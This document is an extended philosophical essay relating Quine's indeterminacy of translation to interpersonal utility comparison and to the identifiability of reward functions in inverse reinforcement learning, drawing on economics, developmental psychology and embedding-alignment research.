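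He then supposes that we also have physical signs of utility, such as facial expressions, heartbeat, brain activity or how readily someone picks one thing over another. He allows these signs to be better than any that scientists are likely to find. Suppose that each unit of utility raises Adam's heart rate by one beat per minute, and that tomato soup raises Eve's by six. This fits the mild account if her heart responds as Adam's does. It also fits the intense account if each unit raises her heart rate by only a tenth of a beat per minute, since 60 times 0.1 is 6. Like Paul with "gavagai" and "tolu", we have changed two things so that they offset each other. To rule out the intense account, we would have to assume that utility produces signs in the same way in everyone, and we can't establish that from the signs.

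So comparisons between people are underdetermined even by this extraordinary evidence. List does not try to settle whether they are also indeterminate.

Anyone who thinks that only what all fitting accounts share is real must conclude that there is no fact about which of the two children has more at stake. The accounts share Adam's preferences and Eve's preferences, but nothing about how the children's stakes compare. That conclusion may be acceptable when the stakes are soup. It is harder to accept if a nurse has one dose of painkiller and two patients with the same injury, the same expressions and the same brain scans. It seems possible that one patient is in far more pain, and that patient would not regard the difference as one of notation. A defender of the view has to deny that this is possible, even though it seems to be.

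Temperature is different because we can put a Fahrenheit thermometer and a Celsius thermometer in the same glass of ice water and see which readings correspond. We have no similar way to compare Adam's feelings with Eve's.

### Fixed points for two people

Giving up on comparisons would be costly. The economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would turn the preferences of several people into a single ranking for the group, and set four modest conditions:

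- the rule works whatever people's preferences are
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people value those two
- no one person always gets their way

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions if we know only how each person ranks the options. List points out that some rules do meet them if we can also compare how well off people are, compare how much they gain from a change, or just tell whether each person is above or below a zero that means the same for everybody.

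List argues, by analogy with translation, that indeterminacy doesn't make such comparisons impossible. Quine never denied that people translate successfully. Once they adopt a manual, they can answer whether two words mean the same relative to that manual. Long-standing conventions usually determine which manual they adopt. When another English speaker says "rabbit", we take her to mean what we mean by it, without considering whether she means undetached rabbit parts.

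For utility, List proposes two substitutes for these conventions. One is to choose two conditions, such as being deprived of everything and having all that one could want, and decide that each counts as equally good for everyone. These conditions fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for thermometers. For the children, we might set no lunch at 0 and a feast of their favorite foods at 10. Suppose Eve's choices between gambles place chowder four tenths of the way from no lunch to a feast and tomato soup six tenths of the way, while Adam's place them at nine tenths and one tenth. We then get the numbers of the mild account, and chowder has the higher total, 13 to 7. Our decision to count a feast the same for both children rules out the intense account, which would make Eve's feast worth 100. No observation rules it out, so List calls this a normative assumption.

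The other substitute is to assume a fixed link between utility and its outward signs, so that six extra heartbeats stand for the same utility in Eve as in Adam. A realist assumes this because they think the link really is the same in everybody. The economist John Harsanyi defended the assumption as good scientific method, arguing that if two people are alike in everything we can observe, it is gratuitous to suppose a hidden difference between them. List thinks we can accept the link for the sake of parsimony even if we don't believe it is literally true, much as we take other English speakers at their word unless we have evidence against it.

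Rossi doubts that parsimony favors this assumption. When the evidence about two people is exactly alike, a theory on which they feel equally strongly is simpler than one on which their feelings secretly differ. But a theory with no claim about how their feelings compare is simpler than either and explains just as much, because what Adam does depends on how strongly he prefers one thing to another, not on how his preferences compare with Eve's. The theory's one disadvantage is that nobody can use it to decide what the children have for lunch by comparing how strongly they feel. Rossi infers that when people find comparisons useful in making decisions, the comparisons are justified because they lead to results that seem fair. This is a good reason to adopt a common scale, but it does not show that anyone has discovered one.

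### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Armstrong has suggested that a single person's reward function may need to be constructed too. In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, he questions cooperative inverse reinforcement learning's assumption that people already know their true reward function. He thinks that a person has partial models of the world, with clear preferences in each, and that these are trustworthy only in familiar situations. The person's reward function is then "constructed from some process of synthesis".

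The difference would affect how a machine should behave. Suppose it asks a woman what she really wants, and she says money and confirms that she is sure. If the machine assumes that she knows her own reward function, it has no reason to ask anything else and will pursue money for her at the expense of everything else. If it assumes that her answer came from a partial model, it will ask whether she would still want money without its usual benefits, for example if there were nothing to buy and everybody despised her. Armstrong admits that the synthesis may fail, but the machine will at least have investigated further.

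His proposal lets the person decide more than List's fixed points do, since she can reject a draft of her own reward function when she sees what follows from it. But if she puts money first when she thinks about work and friendship first when she thinks about her weekends, whoever designs the process still has to choose how much weight to give each ranking, and different weights will produce different reward functions.

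List says that his two methods close the gap without being arbitrary. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit is arbitrary but harmless, because we can convert every reading and nothing else depends on the choice. The same goes for taking "gavagai" to mean "rabbit", which is the shortest translation, and that is reason enough when nobody stands to lose. But the choice of a common scale for Adam and Eve decides who gets the soup they like, so it needs a better reason than convenience, preferably one that the child who loses could accept.

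Fairness is a reason to put both children on a common scale, but it doesn't determine which one. Instead of using no lunch and a feast as the fixed points, we could give each child's preferred soup 10 and the other soup 0. This also treats the children equally, and now both soups have a total of 10. We might object that the new scale leaves out how little Eve minds having chowder when we compare it with going hungry or having a feast. That seems a good objection, but it is a moral argument about what ought to count, and further measurements wouldn't settle it. People can give reasons for and against a choice of scale, so it isn't arbitrary in the way the choice of a temperature scale is, though reasonable people can still disagree about it.

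Evidence puts some limits on the assumption about outward signs. If Eve takes a medicine that slows her heart, we have reason to correct her reading. List recommends assuming a fixed link only as long as the evidence permits. But no evidence could correct for the difference Jevons described, because that difference would leave every outward sign unchanged.

Sometimes we can avoid the choice by using a decision rule that gives the same result on either account. Rossi mentions minimax relative concession, which compares the share of a possible gain that each person gives up and picks the option where the largest such share is smallest. Suppose that neither child gets lunch unless they agree. If they have tomato soup, Adam gives up 8 of a possible 9 units, or 89 percent. If they have chowder, Eve gives up 2 of a possible 6 on the mild account and 20 of a possible 60 on the intense one, which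 is 33 percent either way. The rule therefore picks chowder whichever account of Eve is right. Fairness comes in here too, but as a reason for using the rule. Someone who believed that Eve really felt everything ten times as strongly might well think the rule unfair to her.

Whether that belief could be true affects what we are doing when we choose fixed points. If there is no fact about how Eve's feelings compare with Adam's, our choice makes it true that the chowder has the larger total, just as choosing the Celsius scale makes it true that water freezes at 0 degrees. If there is a hidden fact, our choice is a guess about it. Eve might then lose more than Adam gains every time they have chowder, without either of them ever finding out.

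## Whether more evidence would remove the ambiguity

No observation could show how Eve's feelings compare with Adam's, but more evidence can reduce other ambiguities. Quine assumed from the start that his linguist knew all of the speakers' dispositions to speech, so he could say that no further behavior would help her. A policy describes an agent's behavior in only one environment, so someone who uses Quine's argument to deny that there are facts about preference can appeal only to the ambiguity that would remain after an observer had seen the agent act in every environment.

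### Choosing the agent's environments

Amin and Singh worked out what an observer could learn by choosing the agent's environments. They assumed that the agent always acts optimally, that its reward depends only on the state it is in, and that the observer sees its whole policy each time. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the observer can conclude that y is also rewarding and use the distances to estimate roughly how large its reward is.

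In their general method, the observer first finds the agent's best and worst states by letting it choose between pairs of states, then has it choose between each other state and a gamble on those two. Suppose an almond croissant is the best thing Ana can get and a plain one is the worst. The observer offers her either a roll or a surprise bag containing one of the two croissants, and varies the chance that it is the almond one. If she switches from the roll to the bag when that chance passes 40 percent, the roll is worth 0.4 on a scale from 0 for the plain croissant to 1 for the almond one. Each offer halves the range in which the switch can lie, so ten offers locate it to within a thousandth.

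This method recovers any non-constant reward function, except for its unit and zero point. Amin and Singh call this remaining ambiguity *representational*, and they call ambiguity that a new environment can remove *experimental*. They hold that two reward functions that produce the same behavior in every environment are "not really 'different' reward functions".

But to compare being hungry with being fed, the observer would have to put the hungry man in a world where he could stay fed forever or turn hungry again at will. Amin and Singh admit that this is unrealistic. It is also doubtful that the man is disposed to do anything in particular in such a world, just as Quine doubted that there is a fact about which weapons Caesar would use today.

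In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh let the observer only add walls to a maze of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 to the agent and five were worth 1. With a single maze, the best method they tried misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible recovered the rewards effectively. According to the follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier work aimed only to copy good behavior in the environments at hand. The ambiguity remains even in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the human can help the robot, because the two share a single environment.

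### Two environments or two discount rates

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two environments can be enough if the agent's choices are noisy. They assumed that the observer knows the noise level σ, the discount rates, both environments and both policies, that the same reward function lies behind both policies, and that rewards depend only on the state and the action. In one environment, every reward function that fits has the form

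r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ·avg V(s′),

where V(s) is the value of being in state s and the average is over the states that might come next. The policy supplies the first term. It says nothing about V, and any choice of V gives a reward function that fits.

A second environment gives a second expression for the same r, with its own policy, probabilities and values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action, so n states and m actions give nm equations in 2n unknown values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes no choices. If the equations fix everything else, the observer knows the reward function up to that constant. The unit is already fixed, because σ is known. If the equations have no solution, no reward function fits both policies, and at least one of the assumptions is false.

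Suppose the hungry man can eat a sandwich at home, which is worth 9 to him, or take a bus that is equally likely to stop at café X or café Y, where he will eat. There is no discounting. On one account, the meal is worth 10 at X and 6 at Y, so taking the bus is worth 8 on average. On another, boarding the bus is itself worth 8 to him and the café meals are worth nothing. With σ at 1, he takes the bus about 27 percent of the time on both accounts.

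Now the bus company changes the route so that nine buses in ten stop at X. The bus is worth 9.6 to a man who likes the meals, so he takes it about 65 percent of the time. A man who likes boarding still takes it 27 percent of the time. Shaping made the two accounts match only at the old odds, because it added the cafés' average value at those odds to the reward for boarding.

A change in the man's patience would also distinguish the two accounts. If he discounted the next step by half, with the odds as they were before, the bus would be worth 4 on the first account and 8 on the second.

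Not every pair of environments identifies the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward function. That function would then fit both policies.

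The condition is hard to check in this form. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a test that a computer can run in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix, whose rank is the number of independent equations. They proved that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. For three agents with the same reward function in three environments, the required rank is 3n − 1.

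Observing two agents who share an environment and a reward function but have different discount rates identifies the reward only if the available actions differ enough in where they lead. If every action led to the same states with the same probabilities, an impatient agent would make the same choices as a patient one.

In another case, no number of agents is enough to remove the ambiguity. If part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does, we can add any reward for sunny days without changing the agent's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that this holds even if the weather behaves differently in each environment. However, the limit is on the environments, not on the agent's dispositions. A man who can't change the weather may still be disposed to move to a sunnier town if someone offers him a house there.

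A deadline can sometimes take the place of a second environment. As the deadline approaches, the agent has less future to consider, so its choices depend more on immediate rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that a single environment with a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that rewards stay the same over time, the agent can reach enough different states in enough different ways, and the observer knows what each state is worth to the agent when time runs out. The last condition is demanding, but without it we could offset any pleasure we assume the man takes in getting to a café by assuming that he dislikes being there when time runs out.

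All these proofs also assume perfect data. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the rewards. Suppose an observer infers how much more Ana likes almond croissants than plain ones by changing the odds of the surprise bag from 50 to 51 percent. The bag's value to Ana then changes by a hundredth of the difference between the two croissants, so an error of 0.1 in measuring that change becomes an error of 10 in the inferred difference.

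Researchers often don't need to know the exact reward. Economists, for instance, want to know how traders would respond to a tax that nobody has imposed. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward function that fits two agents also produces the best policy in a third environment, even though the observer can't tell which function is correct. Rawat and Rust cite a similar result from 2022.

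Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined this account without changing its conclusion. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that behavior in a fixed environment also does not determine the rewards for events that have no chance of happening. Some researchers accept the ambiguity and choose one of the reward functions that fit the behavior. The method in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares solution, and the one in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward function has a simple structure.

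Other papers vary the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that have the same features in different layouts. A learner taught in the first recovers a reward that works in both, but one taught in the second may fail in the first, even after unlimited feedback. The choice of environments therefore matters as well as their number. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner creates different environments for the agent it observes, and aims only for "strategic identifiability", a weaker goal than recovering the exact reward.

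### What a reward may depend on

These results seem to conflict with the claim that potential shaping leaves behavior the same in every environment. The explanation is in what a reward is allowed to depend on, as a third account of the man and the bus shows. In this account, he likes arriving at a good café and gets no reward from the food, so the ride is worth 10 if the bus stops at X and 6 if it stops at Y.

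| What the man likes | Reward for the ride | Reward for eating | Worth of the bus at even odds | Worth when nine in ten stop at X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meals | 0 | 10 at X, 6 at Y | 8 | 9.6 |
| Boarding the bus | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Arriving at a good café | 10 if it stops at X, 6 if at Y | 0 | 8 | 9.6 |

The new route rules out the second account but not the third. If the reward for a step can depend on where the step leads, shaping cancels along every path, so changing the odds can't reveal it. Requiring rewards to depend only on the state and the action would exclude the third account, because it assigns two different rewards to the same action in the same state.

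Cao, Cohen and Szpruch leave out rewards that depend on the next state, and remark that for a fixed environment this loses no generality. That is correct, because only the average reward for each action matters while the transition probabilities stay the same. But their main result compares environments, and there the restriction matters. Skalse and colleagues point out that it assumes the agent's reward is the same wherever the action leads, which may or may not be true. Identification is easier still under the stronger restriction that rewards depend on the state alone. According to Kang, one environment can then be enough, as long as only a constant potential produces a shaped reward that is the same for every action.

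Observing behavior in more environments does remove redistribution, the other ambiguity that arises when rewards depend on the next state. At even odds, we know only that Ana's rewards for an almond croissant, x, and a plain one, y, satisfy 0.5x + 0.5y = 5. If we also learn that the bag is worth 9 to her when nine in ten bags contain an almond croissant, then 0.9x + 0.1y = 9, and the two equations give x = 10 and y = 0. In general, we need as many independent sets of odds as there are outcomes.

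Changing the discount rate would reveal the remaining shaping. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions that fit the same behavior at one discount rate can rank policies in opposite orders at another, however close the two rates are. In the example, impatience would make the man value the bus less if he likes the meals, but not if he likes arriving.

But an observer can't change the man's patience as easily as she can change the bus route. A drug that made him impatient might also change what he likes. If the observer watches a more impatient man instead, she has to assume that the two men want the same things, which she can't establish from their choices. So for a single person with a steady discount rate, no change of route or odds would show whether he likes the meal or the arrival. This ambiguity doesn't affect what we should do for him if he is going to finish his journey, since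 the accounts agree about every complete path.

### What a doctor's doubtful cases reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that, for a simple kind of decision, an observer learns more about what people want when those people don't know what their choices will lead to. For example, suppose an emergency room doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat one who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − q)c, and doing nothing has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treatment is the better choice when q is greater than c.

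An observer can learn c by finding the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. A doctor who starts at 20 percent has a c of 0.2, and so counts a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If tests always revealed the truth, the probability q would always be 0 or 1, and every doctor would treat the right patients whatever the value of c. An observer could then watch any number of decisions without learning how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

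Laidlaw and Russell also calculate that an observer who sees log(2/δ)/(pε) decisions can estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where p measures how often patients fall close to the doctor's threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

In the basic result, the doctor minimizes expected cost perfectly. Laidlaw and Russell then allow for a doctor who uses the best rule from a limited set, such as the rules that consider only blood pressure and heart rate. The observer can still recover c if she knows the set. With some further conditions, she can recover it even if she has to work out which of several sets the doctor is using, but she needs to observe many more decisions. If she knows only that the doctor's rule is nearly as good as the best one,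 she can't recover c exactly, however much data she has.

Two other assumptions remove ambiguities. The first is that the observer knows how likely a heart attack is given what the doctor sees, and that the doctor's decisions depend on the same probabilities. Without this assumption, a doctor who starts treating at 20 percent might have a c of 0.4 and believe that heart attacks are twice as likely as they are. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which rules out a doctor who wants patients to die but repeatedly saves them by mistake. This seems a safe assumption about doctors, but it doesn't follow from the record of treatments.

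### Asking people what they want

An observer could ask the man whether he likes the ride or the meal. The philosopher Travis LaCroix has argued that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, which means reliably making an artificial system's goals match human values. Answers to questions can contain information that choices do not.

Skalse and colleagues calculate how much. Suppose we ask someone which of two pieces of behavior is better, and the answers are noisy in the same way as choices. If we ask only about whole paths, much of the shaping ambiguity remains. If we may also ask about single steps, we can recover the reward for every step that could happen. We ask the person to compare the step with nothing at all. If p is the probability of preferring the step, its reward is

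σ log [p/(1 − p)].

We can ask a man to compare a bus ride with nothing and tell him to ignore what comes after the ride. If he prefers the ride half of the time, he gets no reward from the ride itself, however much he likes the café it takes him to. His choices between bus routes could not have shown this, because a real ride always leads somewhere.

He has to understand the instruction, though, and his answers have to depend on his rewards in the way the formula assumes. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Laidlaw and Russell add that people may judge an option differently when someone describes it to them than when they experience it, which is one reason to prefer watching decisions over asking about them.

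An answer is also evidence only if we know what it means, so using answers to infer rewards raises Quine's problem again. Suppose the man says, "I enjoy the meal, not the ride." An interpreter might read his "enjoy" as our "aim at". The sentence would then mean that he rides in order to eat, and we could no longer use it to determine which step he finds rewarding.

Between speakers of one language, this gives little reason for doubt. The interpreter would need another adjustment to explain why the man also says he enjoyed a song that came on the radio by chance, since he hadn't aimed at hearing it, and she would need more adjustments for other remarks. Quine conjectured that such adjustments could succeed for a whole language, but nobody has shown that they could for "enjoy". The man also learned the word from people who used it as we do, for example when they saw a child smiling over a cake.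 The inscrutability of reference doesn't matter here, because the sentence as a whole tells us the same thing whether "meal" stands for meals or for undetached parts of meals.

The unknown planner causes more trouble than translation does. Speech is behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers it too. The man who always takes cake may say that he loves it. He could be a man who loves cake and speaks truthfully, or one who hates cake and always misreports his tastes. His adding that he is being truthful wouldn't settle the matter, because the second man would say the same. We take people at their word because we assume that they usually know what they want and usually try to tell us. Quine's translator makes a similar assumption when she rejects manuals on which speakers keep affirming obvious falsehoods. The assumption is reasonable, but we can't use the man's testimony to support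 it without already relying on it.

### Which ambiguities evidence removes

| Ambiguity | Would more behavior remove it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| How states compare with one another, as with squares x and y in the maze | Yes, if the observer can vary the environment enough | |
| Redistribution over outcomes | Yes, with as many independent sets of odds as outcomes | |
| Potential shaping, if rewards depend only on state and action | Yes, in two sufficiently different environments | |
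| Potential shaping, if rewards may depend on the next state | Not while the discount rate stays the same | Trustworthy answers about single steps |
| The zero point of the rewards | No, unless choices can change the number of steps | Usually nothing, and usually nothing depends on it |
| The unit of the rewards | No | Knowing the noise level, for a noisy agent |
| Belief against utility | No | Knowing the person's beliefs or wants in some other way |
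| Planner against reward | No | An assumption about how people get from wants to actions |

Where more evidence would remove the ambiguity, Quine would have seen ordinary underdetermination, because the observer stopped before she had learned all the man's dispositions and can go back for more. The zero point of the reward scale looks like a choice of notation, even to people who believe there are facts about preference. The ambiguity about the planner is different, because every account that fits the man's behavior has an anti-rational counterpart that makes the same predictions in every environment he might enter.

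## Whether simplicity or a shared nature can pick one account

When no behavior could distinguish two accounts, an observer can still choose the simpler one, or the one that makes the other person more like herself, as linguists do all the time. In a passage from "Ontological Relativity" that *Quine's indeterminacies* quotes, Quine describes the maxim that leads a linguist to write down "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part". The linguist assumes, perhaps without noticing, that a short word probably refers to something that lasts, is much the same throughout and moves as a whole against its background.

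Quine thought this maxim was psychologically plausible and recommended no other. But he held that the linguist imposes it herself, "toward settling what is objectively indeterminate".

Suppose Ruth follows the maxim, lives among the speakers for thirty years and never has a misunderstanding about rabbits. Her success is not evidence for her manual over Paul's, because his predicts the same conversations. It shows only that the maxim saved her work. To count it as evidence for her manual, we would have to argue that the maxim succeeds because the speakers also think in terms of whole objects, and that how they think helps determine what they mean. Quine and his critics disagree about the second claim. The first is psychological, and psychologists have tested it on children.

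### Two-year-olds and the word "blicket"

Quine thought children first learn "mama", "water" and "book" in the same way, as labels for experiences that resemble one another. In his view, they distinguish one more thing from some more stuff only when they master expressions like "a", "another" and the plural.

Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested this with children who had barely begun to use such expressions. In one kind of trial, an experimenter showed a child an unfamiliar object, such as a copper plumbing fixture, and said, "This is my blicket". The child then had to pick the blicket from two new choices, the same fixture in white plastic and a few pieces of copper. In the other kind, the experimenter named a substance, such as a pile of hair gel, and the choices were a different substance in the same arrangement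 and the same gel in a different arrangement.

In the first experiment, the objects had complicated shapes and the substances lay in plain piles, so the children might have chosen by whatever was most striking. The second experiment used plain objects, such as pyramids, and arranged the substances in elaborate shapes. The two-year-olds still chose by shape and number in 89 percent of the object trials but only 32 percent of the substance trials. For children aged two and a half, the figures were 91 and 16 percent.

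Grammar made no detectable difference. Half of the children heard "a blicket" and "some stad", which distinguish an object from a substance in English, and they did no better than those who heard "my blicket" and "my stad". Among the two-year-olds, how well a child used these forms in recorded speech did not predict performance either. The children's choices also did not just reflect a liking for whole things. When the experimenters asked 12 other children which item they wanted to play with, without naming anything, those children picked the whole object 65 percent of the time.

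Shape alone doesn't explain the earlier results, although Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992), in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, acknowledge evidence that three-year-olds extend nouns for objects by shape. In a previous study by Soja, children chose by shape only 73 percent of the time when the alternative was another whole object instead of a few pieces. This suggests that children rejected the pieces so firmly in the earlier results because the pieces were not an object.

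These experiments count against Quine's account of how children learn, but Paul could accept every result. He would translate "blicket" as a word for the undetached parts of a fixture. The plastic fixture has such parts, but the copper pieces on the table are detached, so they are not blickets. The children's choices show that "blicket" doesn't mean copper, but no choice between toys could show whether it means a fixture or the undetached parts of one.

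### Infinitely many candidates

Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, asked how strongly a learner has to prefer some meanings over others to learn a word. In their model, several meanings occur to the learner each time she hears a word, and the right one is always among them. She keeps only the meanings that have occurred to her every time. The mth most likely wrong meaning has probability aₘ of occurring to her on each occasion, so it survives t occasions with probability aₘᵗ.

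They let these probabilities fall very slowly, according to

aₘ = c · m^(−γ),

with c at 0.99 and γ at 0.01. The likeliest wrong meaning then occurs to the learner 99 times in 100, and even the millionth occurs to her about 86 times in 100. Infinitely many wrong meanings occur to her on average each time she hears the word, yet she still learns it. The number of occasions after which only a fraction ε of learners still haven't learned the word is roughly ln ε / ln c. After about 690 occasions, all but one learner in a thousand will know it. The likeliest wrong meaning takes longest to eliminate, and by the time it has gone, the others have almost certainly gone too.

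But if the ranking is too flat, with probabilities falling only in proportion to 1/log m, the learner may never finish, although this matters only with roughly 10¹⁸ candidates or more. She can learn the right meaning even if it doesn't occur to her every time, as long as she keeps count and it occurs to her more often than any other in the long run.

Psychologists often attribute to Quine the claim that infinitely many candidate meanings make learning impossible. Blythe and colleagues refute that claim but doubt that it was his main concern. They think he was worried about meanings that fit every occasion the right one fits, and they accept that a learner couldn't eliminate those by comparing occasions. The learner has to find some of them less plausible from the start.

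They also suggest that strange meanings may not hinder a learner much. If "rabbit part" comes to mind only when "rabbit" does, she eliminates both when she eliminates "rabbit". This helps if the word means "grass", but if it means "rabbit", she never eliminates "rabbit", so "rabbit part" may remain too.

The learner in the model can still eliminate "undetached rabbit part", but only because she once failed to think of it, since it fits everything she sees. A learner who thought of parts more readily would eliminate "rabbit" in the same way, and the two could talk for years without noticing the difference. People probably don't differ like this. Blythe and colleagues point out that languages adapt to their learners, because a word whose meaning nobody could guess would change its meaning. A shared ranking of possible meanings would explain why people learn words so easily, but it makes "rabbit"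 the correct translation only if facts about how people think help determine which translation is correct.

### Matching languages without a dictionary

Computer programs can now do part of a translator's job without questioning speakers or pointing at objects. They rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words or passages so that similar ones get similar lists. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, describes early work by Lample and colleagues on translating words without matched texts. One program adjusted the embeddings of one language until a second program could no longer distinguish them from those of another language.

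Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something similar with whole passages and two language models. Each model produced embeddings of a million passages that the other had not processed. The program that translated between them had to meet three main requirements:

- its translations should look like the second model's own embeddings
- translating an embedding there and back should return the original
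- two passages should be about as similar after translation as before

Jha and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 new passages at a time, checking whether each translated embedding was closest to the second model's embedding of the same passage. It was closest 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair of models. The method was less reliable on medical records, where one pair scored 1 percent, and training was so unstable that they had to run it several times and keep the best result.

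An example with three passages shows why this works. Suppose one model places A and B at a distance of 2, B and C at 3, and A and C at 4. Another places X and Z at 2, X and Y at 3, and Y and Z at 4. The distances match only if we pair A with Z, B with X and C with Y. If the distances had been 3, 3 and 4 in both models, two pairings would have worked, because we could swap two of the passages without changing any distance.

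Holophrastic indeterminacy requires a symmetry in the language, meaning a way to reshuffle its sentences that preserves every relation between them that matters. Suppose that Ruth's and Paul's manuals both pair sentences one to one and preserve those relations. We could translate an English sentence into the native language with Ruth's manual and back with Paul's. If the manuals disagree about whole sentences, doing this for every sentence reshuffles English but preserves the relations, just as swapping two passages preserved the distances. The success of unpaired translation is some evidence that language has no large symmetries, and it supports Hylton's point that links between sentences limit a translator's freedom.

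The evidence is limited because the models learned from similar human writing, and closeness between embeddings only roughly measures how sentences are related. A test on ordinary passages could easily miss a symmetry confined to one subject, such as Quine's rival theories of space. The experimenters could also score the matches because they knew which passage had produced each embedding, but nobody can look up the right translation of a native's sentence.

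Matching text to images is harder. *RankAlign* (2026) explains that programs search for the pairing of categories under which the relations within each medium agree best. Because similarity scores may not be comparable between media, it tries using only their order. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) makes such matching more reliable by pooling many models. Researchers disagree about how close the match will get. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that improvements in recent language models no longer bring them closer to vision models, and notes that an image can fit many captions and a caption many images. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that better language models do continue to match vision models more closely if the captions are clean and informative, but still much less closely than two models of the same medium match each other.

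Even a perfect match between embeddings would not rule out proxy functions. An embedding belongs to a word or a sentence, and a proxy function changes only which objects the words stand for. "London is foggy" has the same place among other sentences whether "London" stands for London or for Everest. Adding images doesn't help, since a picture of a rabbit is also a picture of undetached rabbit parts. Some researchers think the models are converging on one representation of reality, though according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) there is no consensus about what they are converging on. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues say that similar structure doesn't guarantee that a model uses concepts as people do.

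### Why the simplest account is the wrong one

Simplicity favors Ruth, because Paul needs extra rules for number words and for "white". Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't also favor the man who likes cake over the man who hates it and always takes what he hates. They measure the complexity K of anything by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and compare pairs of a planner p and a reward function R that fit a policy π.

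1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. A program for the pair plus a short instruction is therefore a program for the policy, so K(p, R) can't be much smaller than K(π).
2. Short instructions also turn the policy into the three pairs that fit the man who always takes cake. In general terms, he acts by habit and wants nothing, he gets a reward for doing whatever π does, or he is anti-rational and averse to doing whatever π does.
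3. These *degenerate* pairs are therefore hardly more complex than π, and by step 1 no fitting pair is much simpler than they are.
4. The pair that we would call right must also say how far the person falls short of what he wants in every situation. This probably takes information that π doesn't contain, so the right pair is probably more complex.

In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes all the prices these people would offer, but the right pair must also specify how much of each price was a mistake.

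Suppose the man's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair takes 1,010 and the right pair takes 1,300. A standard way to favor simplicity is to halve an account's probability for each extra bit. The right pair then starts out 2²⁹⁰ times less probable than the degenerate one, and no observation of the man can change this ratio, because both pairs predict everything he does.

Simplicity also does not distinguish the right pair from its anti-rational counterpart. Reversing both signs takes only a short instruction, so the two pairs are about equally complex.

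The comparison depends on the programming language. We could invent one in which the single character "0" stands for the right pair, but then we would have chosen the answer ourselves by choosing the language. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. They show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Looking for the simplest reward function or the simplest planner doesn't help either, because the simplest reward function is zero everywhere and the simplest planner may just take the highest immediate reward.

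Step 4 is the weakest, and they call it a conjecture. They support it by noting that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, that people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for inferring what people want from their behavior. The step could fail, because the shortest program for the man's policy may itself store what he wants and work out how to get it. The right pair might then be nearly as simple as the policy. Simplicity still wouldn't select it, because the degenerate pairs and its anti-rational counterpart would be about as simple.

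### What people assume about one another

When people say that the man likes cake, they rely on assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People often agree in their judgments about one another, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share these assumptions.

They illustrate the problem with a poker player who has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but her opponent is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want to win money and judge from her cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If she stays in when she knows that her hand is better, we can conclude that she wants the money, but only by assuming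 that people try to bring about what they want.

An observer who assumes that humans have a common nature can use herself as a model of others, which helps her compare people. If everyone gets from wants to actions in the same way, two people who make opposite choices want opposite things. But the assumption doesn't establish what that way is, because all of us could be anti-rational, with our rewards reversed to match. Evolution alone can't rule this out, since natural selection acts on what animals do. An animal that hated food and always pursued what it hated would eat as well as any other. To rule out anti-rationality, the observer has to rely on what she knows of her own wants or on a theory of what wanting is.

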